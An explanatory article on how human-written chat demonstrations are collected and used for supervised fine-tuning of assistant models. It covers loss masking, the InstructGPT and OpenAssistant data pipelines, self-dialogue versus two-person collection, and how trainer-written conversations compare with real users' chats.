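# Human-Written Chat Demonstrations for Fine-Tuning Assistant Models

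## What is a chat demonstration, and how does a model learn from it?

A chat demonstration is an example conversation between a user and an AI assistant. Developers collect these conversations, often thousands of them, and train a language model to reproduce the assistant's side. The user's text is the prompt, and the assistant's text is the response. In a human-written demonstration, a person writes the response and often the prompt too. These writers, some paid and some volunteers, are called labelers, annotators, contractors or crowd workers in the literature. "Trainer" is a convenient word for all of them.

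### Continuing text and answering questions

Fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model, often called a base model. Its developers have trained it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given any text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

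This procedure does not mark questions as needing answers. On a web page, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question or a list of options. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) printed real cases from GPT-3, OpenAI's large pretrained model of 2020. After a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. After a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they add that GPT-3 does answer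 the code question about half the time.

So a pretrained model can often produce the answer, but it might produce a different continuation instead. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. Newer pretrained models have the same problem. In an exercise from the RLHF Book, the pretrained version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, rambles, repeats the prompt and prints malformed formatting marks. After a few hundred training steps on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations, the model answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

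### How a conversation becomes training data

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) defines a training example as a series of question-and-answer pairs, (Q₁, A₁) to (Qₙ, Aₙ), where n may be 1. The PLLuM project, which built Polish language models for Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, began with single pairs. The team later added more than 3,500 dialogues of about 12 turns each, because a single pair cannot represent role-play or a task that the user specifies over several messages.

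In a data file, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a text and a role label such as "user" or "assistant". For example, the user might ask "What is the capital of France?" and the assistant answer "The capital of France is Paris.", after which the user asks "And of Italy?" and the assistant answers "Rome." Many conversations also open with a message in a third role, "system", which holds standing instructions such as the tone to adopt.

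A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a short script called the chat template joins the messages together. It puts a special token and the name of the role before each message, and another special token after it. These markers show which speaker wrote each message. When someone uses the finished assistant, the same template formats their message and then adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model continues the text until it produces the marker that closes the turn. So the assistant still only continues text, but its training has made an answer the likely continuation.

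### The loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model to predict the responses in a set of demonstrations. It uses the same loss function as pretraining, the loss being the number that training makes smaller. The usual difference lies in which tokens count. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{< t})$$

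Here $p(x_t \mid x_{< t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token at position t of the demonstration, given all the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turns and 0 for all others. The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to zero, and the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the loss is high when the model gives the trainer's words low probability. Dividing by the sum of the mask averages the loss over the counted tokens.

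The end of the conversation about capitals can serve as an example, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Token | Side | Mask | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | user | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 (ignored) |
| Rome | assistant | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | assistant | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| marker that closes the turn | assistant | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The three counted values add up to 1.83, so the average loss is 0.61. "Italy" isn't counted, although the model gave it a very low probability. Including it would raise the average to 1.44 over four tokens. Training calculates which way to change each of the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, changes them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch of examples. If the three probabilities each reach 0.9, the loss on these tokens falls to 0.11. The closing marker is also counted, so the model learns where to stop.

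Throughout this process, the context comes from the demonstration, so even if the model would have chosen a word other than "Rome", its next prediction starts from "Rome". *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses the same kind of mask for a model that calls software tools, setting it to 0 for both the tools' output and the user's messages. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the training script measures the length of everything before the assistant's turn and gives each of those positions a label of −100, which the loss function skips.

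In a conversation with several responses, some developers count every assistant turn and others only the last. Counting only the last would leave just "Rome." in the example, unless the developer also splits the conversation in two and trains on each response separately. In an average over tokens, a response of 500 tokens has a hundred times the weight of a response of five. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on another Polish model, describes trying to even out the influence of examples by increasing the size of each training step with the square root of the number of tokens in the batch.

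### What the mask means for a conversation by one writer

When one person writes both sides of a chat, the mask means that the model learns to copy only the assistant turns. The user turns set the situations in which it practises. If a trainer writes a curt, misspelled question and then answers it, the model learns to respond to such questions as the trainer did, not to write curt, misspelled text. If no trainer plays a confused or angry user, the data contain no direct example of how to respond to one.

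The model copies even the punctuation of the assistant turns. Polish style rules call for no comma between an e-mail's closing phrase and the signature, but many writers add one. Early versions of the PLLuM models sometimes included the comma and sometimes left it out. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written e-mail examples were enough to get the models to follow this convention and several others consistently.

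In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to produce the user's turns, rather than the assistant's, in 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the fit by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The loss of 0.61 in the table corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.84. On messages from users outside the training data, their model reached 5.60, compared with 26.19 for Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3 and 98.29 for the pretrained model. They conclude that a pretrained model is neutral between the two roles and can be trained towards either.

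Training with masked prompts still changes how the model handles prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after SFT with the usual mask and found that they assigned lower probability to the prompts afterward, even though the loss excluded prompt tokens. This seems at odds with the perplexities above, where the assistant version of Llama 3 predicted users' messages better than the pretrained version did. Meta's model went through much more than one round of SFT, and its familiarity with the chat format may explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

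### Training on the prompts as well

Developers usually justify masking prompts by saying that an assistant doesn't need to write users' questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise them. Some developers include prompts in the loss, at full or reduced weight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once gave prompt tokens a default weight of 0.01, but dropped the option in January 2024. If one trainer wrote both sides of a conversation, including the prompts also teaches the model to imitate the trainer playing the user.

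In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tried ten prompt weights between 0 and 1 on two Llama models and three datasets. On the dataset with long prompts and very short responses, the weight made a significant difference, and about 0.24 gave the best overall results. On the other two, where responses were longer than prompts, they found no significant effect.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared the usual mask with a full loss on prompts and reached a similar view. The full loss helped most when prompts were long and responses brief, or when examples were few. On one such dataset, an AI judge preferred the model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 9.8% of the time with the full loss, up from 4.4% with the mask. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, this rate barely changed (33.1% against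 32.9%), but the average over 18 standard tasks rose from 48.8 to 49.6. The researchers attribute the gains to less overfitting, meaning the model memorised less of its training responses. With the full loss, the model trained on LIMA fitted the LIMA responses slightly worse and responses from another dataset better. The researchers do not propose the full loss as a replacement for ordinary SFT.

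Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest test so far, varying the loss weights on prompts and responses separately over 525 training runs with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The usual mask did not have the best average score over five benchmarks in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and full loss on both prompts and responses was best in one. The best weights beat the usual mask by 6.55% on average.

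That figure overstates what a developer could expect, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report it. The best of 35 will usually beat any one of them by luck alone. One result suggests how much luck is involved. For Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best setting gave prompts no weight and responses a weight below 1. That multiplies the usual loss by a constant and leaves its aim unchanged, yet the score was 1.57% higher. Gains of 10 to 20% in other combinations are harder to attribute to luck. The best prompt weight in this study also tended to rise with the length of responses relative to prompts, the reverse of the earlier pattern, though the correlation rests on only three datasets.

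Smaller comparisons give mixed results or show little difference. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), the mask lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and the team kept counting the prompts in the loss. The usual mask looks more like a sensible convention than a proven optimum. There is little evidence for abandoning it for conversations with full-length responses, which are what most trainers write.

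### Behaviour cloning and the later stages

SFT on demonstrations is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did, without a separate measure of success. The loss compares the model's predictions only with the trainer's words. If the trainer had written "Milan" instead of "Rome", training would have raised the probability of "Milan". Giving a high probability to a correct response in other words, such as "It is Rome", would not reduce the loss. Some researchers argue that training that does not check for truth can teach a model to make claims without having learned whether they are correct.

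Ouyang and colleagues found that a model's responses can improve even when its imitation of demonstrations does not. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of the responses kept rising, so the researchers trained for 16 passes.

SFT comes after pretraining and before training on judgements of the model's own responses. OpenAI's 2022 procedure did much to establish this order. SFT uses far less compute than pretraining, about 0.13% as much for Ouyang and colleagues' largest model. Developers also change the model in smaller steps during SFT. For OLMo 2, the peak step size was 30 times smaller than in pretraining. Some developers now add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and SFT.

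Preference data, usually used in the stage after SFT, consist of human judgements about which of several model responses is better. A trainer giving a preference only has to recognise a good response, not compose one as a demonstration requires. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, trainers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison includes a worse response as well as a better one, so it shows what to avoid, which a demonstration does not. However, a demonstration can be better than any response the model yet produces.

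## How does a trainer write both sides of a conversation?

According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote demonstration conversations "in which they played both sides—the user and an AI assistant". OpenAI gave them access to model-written suggestions, which are drafts that a trainer may use, edit or ignore. It then converted the demonstrations for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, into dialogue form and mixed them with the new conversations.

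The announcement does not give the number of dialogues, their length, the trainers' instructions or how often the trainers used the suggestions. Two months later, Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023), a comparison of five chat assistants, used InstructGPT's 12,700 examples as a stand-in for ChatGPT's figure, with a guess that the real number was much higher. OpenAI later released part of its guidelines. InstructGPT and projects outside OpenAI provide fuller descriptions of how people write training conversations.

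### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

Before a trainer can write a response, someone has to supply a prompt. OpenAI's customers were already sending text to GPT-3 through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model, but few of them sent instructions. They had learned to write the beginning of a document for GPT-3 to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after "Theo". To train a first model that accepted instructions, Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked trainers to write prompts of three kinds:

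- For a plain prompt, the trainer made up any task, as long as the tasks varied.
- For a few-shot prompt, the trainer wrote an instruction and several solved cases. The instruction might be "Give the sentiment for a tweet", and the cases would be tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". Five solved tweets gave five training examples, each with four of the tweets and their answers in the prompt and the fifth answer as the response.
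- For a user-based prompt, the trainer worked from the uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. Another trainer first reduced the applications to vague task descriptions, so that nobody could recognise the applicant.

OpenAI released the resulting model for testing in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, sent the kind of prompt that had been missing. Each time they switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most about 200 from each organization, and filtered personal information out of the training set.

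When a prompt came from a customer, the trainer played only the assistant. They had to work out what a stranger wanted, and the researchers told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

Customers' prompts came to dominate the later stages of training, but not SFT:

| Stage | Training prompts from trainers | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Preference data | 6,623 | 26,584 |
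| Reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that trainers would probably prefer | 0 | 31,144 |

Trainers wrote 89% of the 12,725 SFT prompts for InstructGPT. The total overstates their variety, because the researchers made several examples from each few-shot instruction. The responses were also short, averaging 38 tokens for trainers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Half of the responses to trainers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. Most examples were a single task with a single answer, and even among the customers' prompts in the preference data, only 8.4% were chat. OpenAI says the dialogue format lets ChatGPT answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, both of which were rare in the InstructGPT data.

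### Two people in two roles

Long before machines could hold a conversation, researchers who needed human-machine dialogues usually had a person play the machine. *Taskmaster-1* (2019), which describes a collection of task-oriented dialogues, traces this method, called Wizard of Oz, to Kelley, who introduced it in 1984. The user believes they are talking to an automated system, but a hidden person, the wizard, produces the replies. Users are deceived because people speak to machines differently than they speak to each other, as *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) explains, and designers of dialogue systems need to know how people speak to machines.

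A session starts with a scenario for the user. In *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a project with 92 trained workers, the person in the user role read a description of a goal. They then gave the system their requirements step by step, asked for the matching information, and ended the conversation when they believed the task was complete. The project encouraged them to write in their own style.

The wizard's side takes more preparation. In *Frames* (2017), the wizard read the user's typed message, searched a database and decided what to say next. Twelve people produced these dialogues in pairs over 20 days. *CRWIZ* (2020) gave wizards a menu of prepared replies, which let untrained crowd workers act as wizards. The stock phrasing also helped convince users that they were talking to a machine.

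Some later projects dropped the deception. Often two crowd workers took the two roles, and neither could control what the other did. *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018) notes that a worker playing the user may state every requirement in one message, which real users may not do. It proposes having software generate the outline of each dialogue and asking workers only to rephrase it. The paper also calls Wizard of Oz collection expensive, mainly because workers had to label the purpose of each utterance and mark details such as dates and places. Dialogue systems of that period needed those labels, but SFT needs only the text and the speaker's role, so collecting conversations for a chat model avoids much of this expense.

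### One person in both roles

In a self-dialogue, one person writes both speakers' turns. *Taskmaster-1* combined self-dialogues with spoken dialogues between two people. In the spoken dialogues, crowd workers played users and trained agents played the assistant, with software reading the agents' words aloud in a synthetic voice. The other 7,708 conversations were self-dialogues, each written by a single crowd worker.

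A trainer who writes both sides doesn't need a partner online at the same time and can revise earlier turns. But the trainer also knows what both speakers know. *Taskmaster-1* prints a two-person dialogue in which the agent asks the user to spell the name of a cinema, and the user spells out "Neshaminy". Someone writing both parts has no reason to think of that question. Several experiments have tested how much this matters.

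ChatGPT's trainers worked this way and also had model-written suggestions. Meta's trainers did something similar on a smaller scale. *Llama 2* (2023) prints two examples from its SFT data, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and in each the same person wrote both the prompt and the answer.

### A tree that volunteers extend

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant, divided the work much more finely. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website, usually one message or one judgement at a time. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explains that little was therefore lost if a volunteer left mid-conversation.

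The conversations had the form of trees. An opening prompt is the root, and any message can have several replies, each starting a different branch. A path from the root to any message is a complete conversation up to that point. Each tree went through five steps:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. So many people chose this task that a lottery decided which prompts would continue.
2. Other volunteers labelled the prompt, checking for spam and violations of the guidelines and rating its quality.
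3. Volunteers added replies, as the assistant or as the user, after reading the conversation so far.
4. Others labelled the replies in the same way.
5. Volunteers who saw two or more assistant replies to the same message ranked them.

Software tracked the state of each tree. A new tree started in the "initial prompt review" state, where three people reviewed the prompt under the published settings. If they found spam or unsuitable content, the tree moved to "aborted low-grade" and left the dataset. Otherwise it entered the "growing" state, and the software handed out tasks for it until it reached its maximum size and moved to the "end" state. A moderator could stop a tree at any time, which put it in the "halted by moderator" state. The software could do the same automatically when more than 25 people had declined to reply to one of the tree's messages.

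The target in the published settings was nine messages per tree, with at most two assistant replies to each user message and one user reply to each assistant message. A tree that grows evenly therefore has one opening prompt, two responses, a follow-up to each response and two responses to each follow-up, or 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages. It contains four overlapping conversations, each with two user messages and two responses. The settings changed during collection, and the finished trees average 8.4 messages.

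The released dataset has 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 of the trees are complete, and these contain 92,365 messages. Another 52,159 trees consist of a single opening prompt that was still waiting in the lottery. People wrote 152,867 of the messages and a model wrote the other 8,576, about 5%, although Kilcher and colleagues call the corpus human-generated.

Conversation trees provide demonstrations and preference data from the same work, since the alternative replies to a message can be ranked against each other. However, nobody plans a whole conversation. Several volunteers may write the assistant's replies in a single thread, and none of them knows where the user's questions will lead. The person who writes a follow-up question may also not be the one who asked the first.

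### Talking to an early model

Once a developer has a model that gives passable answers, a trainer can play the user and let the model play the assistant. When a response falls short, the trainer or a colleague rewrites it, and the corrected text becomes the response to imitate. Trainers then spend their time on mistakes the model actually makes. The trainer has to correct each faulty response before continuing the conversation, or end the example there, because a user message that replies to the faulty version may make no sense after the correction.

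Developers can also have people judge the model's responses in such conversations. For *LaMDA* (2022), Google's early conversational model, three US crowd workers assessed the safety of each response in ordinary, sensitive and deliberately provocative conversations. OpenAI took conversations between trainers and an early ChatGPT, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them to produce preference data.

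The correction step works on any existing text. Contributors to the *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection, gave existing prompts and responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and edited those that fell short. Many of the original responses were only one word long, so the project encouraged contributors to add detail and context.

### What writing guidelines ask for

All these methods need a description of the assistant the trainer plays. OpenAssistant published its guidelines in full. As reproduced by Kilcher and colleagues, they say the assistant should be friendly, stay polite even to a rude user, and present only information that credible sources support. It should also explain technical terms, ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and keep its replies concise. However, a progress bar under the website's text box encouraged volunteers to write longer messages.

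Ouyang and colleagues published instructions that describe a similar character, though they wrote this version for people rating responses in the final tests. A good response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It does not assume that "football" means the American game. If a question contains a false premise, the response corrects it instead of hedging. For borderline cases, raters asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

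Instructions can also change the character between stages. Trainers put helpfulness first when making the training data, but in these final tests, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. The researchers left it to later work to determine when a model should refuse.

OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT, dated July 2022, covered refusals. OpenAI released part of them in February 2023. According to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), the assistant should decline requests for inappropriate content, such as text that promotes hatred or glorifies violence, with the words "I can't answer that." On "culture war" topics such as abortion, it should describe the views of others and not judge one group as good or bad. It may write an argument for using more fossil fuels. If asked to defend genocide, it should not argue in its own voice but may describe what historical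 people and movements argued.

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the guidelines it gave to reviewers who rated possible model outputs. Some were specific and others were general, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and OpenAI met the reviewers weekly to answer questions. The trainers who wrote the original dialogues may have had different guidelines.

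OpenAssistant's guidelines, by contrast, favor warning of dangers and explaining the assistant's weaknesses over rejecting a whole category of requests, although the assistant should still decline illegal or highly inappropriate ones. OpenAssistant also told volunteers playing the user not to write prompts that the assistant could only refuse. If they complied, the dataset contains few plain refusals.

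Some rules for the user's side also leave the assistant without training examples of the careless messages that many real users send. OpenAssistant asked for questions that reflect real needs, with varied wording and politeness, but banned typing errors. The criteria for the *Aya Dataset* require prompts without spelling or grammar mistakes.

The OpenAssistant guidelines also define what the assistant says about itself. If a user presses for an opinion, the assistant should say that it has no personal opinions by default and present at least two common viewpoints. On high-risk subjects such as medicine, it should warn that a language model can make mistakes. It should not give information that it could not have, such as the current weather, even if the volunteer writing the reply knows it.

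In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), an OpenAI employee explained that ChatGPT should not claim an identity or abilities it lacks. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" was not explicitly required, but emerged during training because the people ranking responses liked it.

Guidelines of this kind have since come to address models as well as trainers. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, as guidance for researchers and trainers who create data. The draft drew partly on earlier internal instructions, and OpenAI was already working on ways for models to learn from it directly. Most of the October 2025 *Model Spec* consists of instructions addressed to the model. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a related approach at Anthropic, which trains its Claude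 models using a written "constitution" of principles.

### A worked example

Suppose a trainer receives this invented brief: "Write a three-turn conversation in which someone asks for everyday practical help. The user should reveal more as they go and ask one question the assistant cannot know the answer to." A turn is one user message and the response to it.

The trainer first decides who the user is, for example someone with tomato plants on a balcony who is about to go away for five days. Many people would not explain all that at once, so the trainer's first message as the user is only, "I'm going on holiday and I'm worried about my plants. What should I do?" The trainer saves the other details for later turns.

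The trainer now has to write the response without using what they know about the tomatoes. Advice about balcony pots would fit the situation, but nothing in the prompt supports it, and a model trained on it would learn to guess. The trainer writes, "How long will you be away, and are the plants indoors or outside? For two or three days, watering houseplants well just before you leave is usually enough." The second sentence is useful even if the user never replies.

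Writing as the user, the trainer answers, "Five days. They're tomatoes in pots on my balcony, and nobody can come by to water them." Having nobody to water the plants rules out the easiest advice and makes the next response harder to write. If the trainer had typed "theyre", OpenAssistant's rules would require correcting it, while a project collecting realistic prompts might keep the mistake.

For the second response, the trainer looks up how quickly potted tomatoes dry out and finds half a dozen ways to water them. This user needs one that works, so the trainer chooses one instead of listing all six, and writes: "In warm weather, potted tomatoes can dry out in a day or two, so one watering won't last. Move the pots into the shade and water them well. Then run a cotton cord from a bucket of water into the soil of each pot, with the bucket a little higher than the pots. Try it for a day before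 you leave."

The brief still calls for a question the assistant cannot answer, so the trainer has the user ask, "Will it be hot here next week?" The trainer could check a forecast, but the model has no access to one or to the user's location. A correct forecast in the demonstration would therefore train the model to make one up. Instead, the trainer writes, "I can't see weather forecasts, so check one for your area. If it's going to be hot, use a bigger bucket, because the plants will need more water."

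The trainer then reads the dialogue from the start. Raters of *ConvoLearn* (2026), a dataset for training AI tutors, had to say whether each exchange felt like a full conversation and whether anything in it seemed robotic, vague or repetitive. Trainers can usefully ask the same questions about their own work. If the trainer decides that the cotton cord is too fiddly and recommends a watering spike instead, the bucket in the third response no longer makes sense, and that response has to change too. A trainer writing both sides can go back and fix it, unlike two people chatting live.

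## Do conversations written by trainers resemble those of real users?

Real users can't foresee how the assistant will respond, and they often don't know which details it needs. A trainer who writes both sides has neither problem, so conversations written this way might contain fewer misunderstandings, vague requests and changes of mind than real ones.

The most direct evidence comes from three projects, published between 2017 and 2019, that collected dialogues for social chatbots and booking systems. None of them tested how a modern assistant performs with real users after training on self-dialogues, in which one person writes both sides.

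### Self-dialogues and two-person dialogues

*Edina* (Krause, Damonte and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Edinburgh's entry in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for conversational chatbots. The team first paired crowd workers to chat about a topic, but waiting for two people to be online together slowed the work. They then asked individual workers to write both sides of a conversation about films, music or sport, with few instructions. The team gathered about 20,000 conversations in one period of about 20 days. In total, they collected 24,283 conversations from 2,717 workers for just under $18,000, or about 74 cents per conversation.

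The conversations in which one worker wrote both sides were livelier than a string of questions and answers. Workers often gave the two speakers different opinions, and a single line sometimes answered the previous one and then moved the conversation on. The speakers could go into detail because both knew the topic equally well. In the two-person chats, misunderstandings often took several turns to clear up. Krause and colleagues considered this a drawback of two-person chats, because handling such exchanges would have made their chatbot more complex. A general assistant has to handle them, so their absence from the single-worker conversations is a gap in the data for SFT.

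In *Talking to myself*, members of the same team (Fainberg, Krause and colleagues, 2018) collected 618 two-person conversations and compared them with self-dialogues. Each worker in a two-person conversation had to send 15 messages, and the median worker needed 14.9 minutes, compared with 6.5 for a self-dialogue. About 32% of the two-person conversations were incomplete, and in another 35%, one person left and the other finished alone by imagining the partner's replies. Only a third were therefore completed by two people.

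Fainberg and colleagues judged the self-dialogues better overall than the two-person chats, at half the cost. Most of the two-person chats either needed many clarifications or had a partner with little to say about the topic. The researchers based this judgement on their own reading of the conversations, without blind ratings.

One of their two-person examples contains a misunderstanding that a single writer would be likely to miss. A Pittsburgh Steelers fan claims that no other American football team has won as many titles, and a Green Bay Packers fan says the Packers have won more. The Steelers fan first thinks this refers to division titles, then thinks the Packers' 13 championships are 13 appearances in the final. Ten messages pass before they discover that one was counting only Super Bowls and the other was also counting earlier titles. Someone writing both parts would have known from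 the start which titles each fan meant.

Speakers in self-dialogues do sometimes change their minds. In one printed example, a speaker who calls the singer Ed Sheeran overrated ends by asking to borrow the album. But the other speaker's arguments lead to this change in an orderly way, and real conversations are often less orderly.

*Taskmaster-1* also compares its self-dialogues with its 5,507 spoken dialogues, on six tasks such as ordering pizza and booking cinema tickets. The self-dialogues never contained misunderstandings that led to frustration, and they followed a reasonable path even when the worker included an error or an unavailable option. Workers could write about problems when asked to. In one example, where the instructions called for trouble with tickets, the user tries two films, finds every suitable showing sold out and politely gives up. But the workers could not recreate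 the hesitations and more complicated errors of the spoken dialogues, which the paper describes as important for a model's accuracy and coverage. Complicated errors also occur in typed chat, though hesitations matter less there.

The project's instructions help explain the difference. Before writing a self-dialogue about cinema tickets, a worker had to look up the cinema, the showtimes and the prices. The worker playing the user in a two-person dialogue only had to choose a film and a city. The writer of a self-dialogue therefore already knew everything the assistant would tell the user. Two-person dialogues were not always spontaneous either, because the project sometimes told users to change their minds after ordering, or told agents to say that an item was unavailable.

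Self-dialogues cost about a sixth as much as spoken two-person dialogues, and by some measures they were more varied. In samples of 5,000 dialogues of each kind, the self-dialogues contained 17,275 different words and the two-person dialogues 13,490. A model trained on the self-dialogues also predicted them less accurately, with a perplexity of 16.28 compared with 6.44 for the two-person dialogues. *Taskmaster-1* interprets this as a sign of diversity. However, trained agents played the assistant in every two-person dialogue, following set instructions, which would make those dialogues more predictable whatever the users said. Varied text also doesn't necessarily resemble what real users write.

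### Trainers' prompts and real prompts

InstructGPT's data allow a rough comparison with people who were using a language model for their own purposes. Ouyang and colleagues had trainers label features of the prompts for SFT and for the preference data:

| Feature of the training prompts | SFT (11% from customers) | Preference data (80% from customers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Sensitive content | 0.9% | 6.9% |
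| Asks for opinionated content | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Sets explicit constraints, other than on safety | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| Needs an answer based on text in the prompt | 27.4% | 19.4% |

Trainers seem to have imitated the form of customers' requests well. They were about as likely as customers to set constraints, such as a maximum length, and to ask for opinions. Sensitive content differed much more, and was almost eight times as common in the preference data. The gap in ambiguity is smaller than one might expect, and may come partly from the rule that let trainers skip very unclear prompts when writing demonstrations. The researchers also changed the labels during the project, so small differences mean little.

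It is hard to imagine a trainer writing some of the prompts that real users send. The researchers published examples they had invented to resemble customers' prompts. One consists only of the words "start with where", and another asks about the "indiginous people of New Zealand".

Trainers' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, compared with 67 for customers' prompts. But many of the trainers' prompts were few-shot prompts, which are long because they include examples, so the difference does not show that trainers ask longer questions.

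Since 2023, researchers have also had large public collections of conversations with chat assistants. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations anonymously, and collected about a million conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains another million from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

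Real users' conversations differ most obviously from InstructGPT's data in language. A classifier marked about 96% of the InstructGPT prompts as English, and the researchers suspect the true share is 99% or more. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), 478,498 of WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations (46%) are in English. For LMSYS-Chat-1M the share is about 78%. The InstructGPT figure includes prompts from OpenAI's early customers, so trainers are not the only reason for the gap. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat users also switch languages within a conversation and make ambiguous requests.

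Real conversations are also short. WildChat averages about 2.5 turns per conversation, and the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 1.9. Most InstructGPT demonstrations had a single turn, but the Edina project asked for ten turns on its main topics, and *Taskmaster-1* required at least ten. A ten-turn minimum excludes the many conversations in which a user asks one question and leaves. OpenAssistant's target of two user messages per branch was closer to the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M averages.

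Real users' topics differ from one chat log to another. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, found that WildChat had a cluster of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had one about chemistry. WildChat also had more creative writing. Trainers asked to invent varied tasks might easily overlook Midjourney, but they might also cover subjects that neither group of users asked about.

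### A test against academic tasks

An experiment with InstructGPT gave early evidence that the source of the prompts affects how well a model serves its users. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0, which add instructions to existing academic language tasks such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage. They compared the results with their own SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Trainers judged the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training.

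People preferred the FLAN model's response to the SFT model's in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%. The paper's introduction calls the FLAN and T0 models only "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It also reports that InstructGPT, which had further training on preferences, won 73.4% of comparisons with the SFT model.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, academic tasks tend to be ones that software can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make academic datasets as varied as real users' requests.

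The experiment changed both the prompts and the responses, so it can't separate their effects. Answers in academic datasets are often just a label or a few words, while trainers write answers meant to please a reader. Still, the result is encouraging for trainer-written prompts. Trainers wrote most of the prompts used to train the SFT model, and it served real users much better than models trained on about 80 times as many academic examples.

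### What imitations of users leave out

Research on simulated users describes real user turns in more detail. A simulated user is a model that plays the user so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. Trainers may well imitate users better than models do. But a model assigned a user's goal has a similar problem to a trainer with a brief, because both are given the whole task at the start.

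Naous and colleagues compared the user model they trained on WildChat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024. They told GPT-4o to act as a user, spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos.

| Measure | Real users | Trained user model | GPT-4o acting as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in wording between opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
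| Overlap with the wording of a summary of the user's goal | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| A detector's average confidence that a person wrote the text | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |

Real users phrase similar requests in many ways, and they reveal what they want gradually instead of restating the goal. They also stop when they have what they need, usually without saying so. When simulating a user, GPT-4o almost never ended the conversation at the right point. Asking it for short messages and typos was not enough for the detector to classify its text as human.

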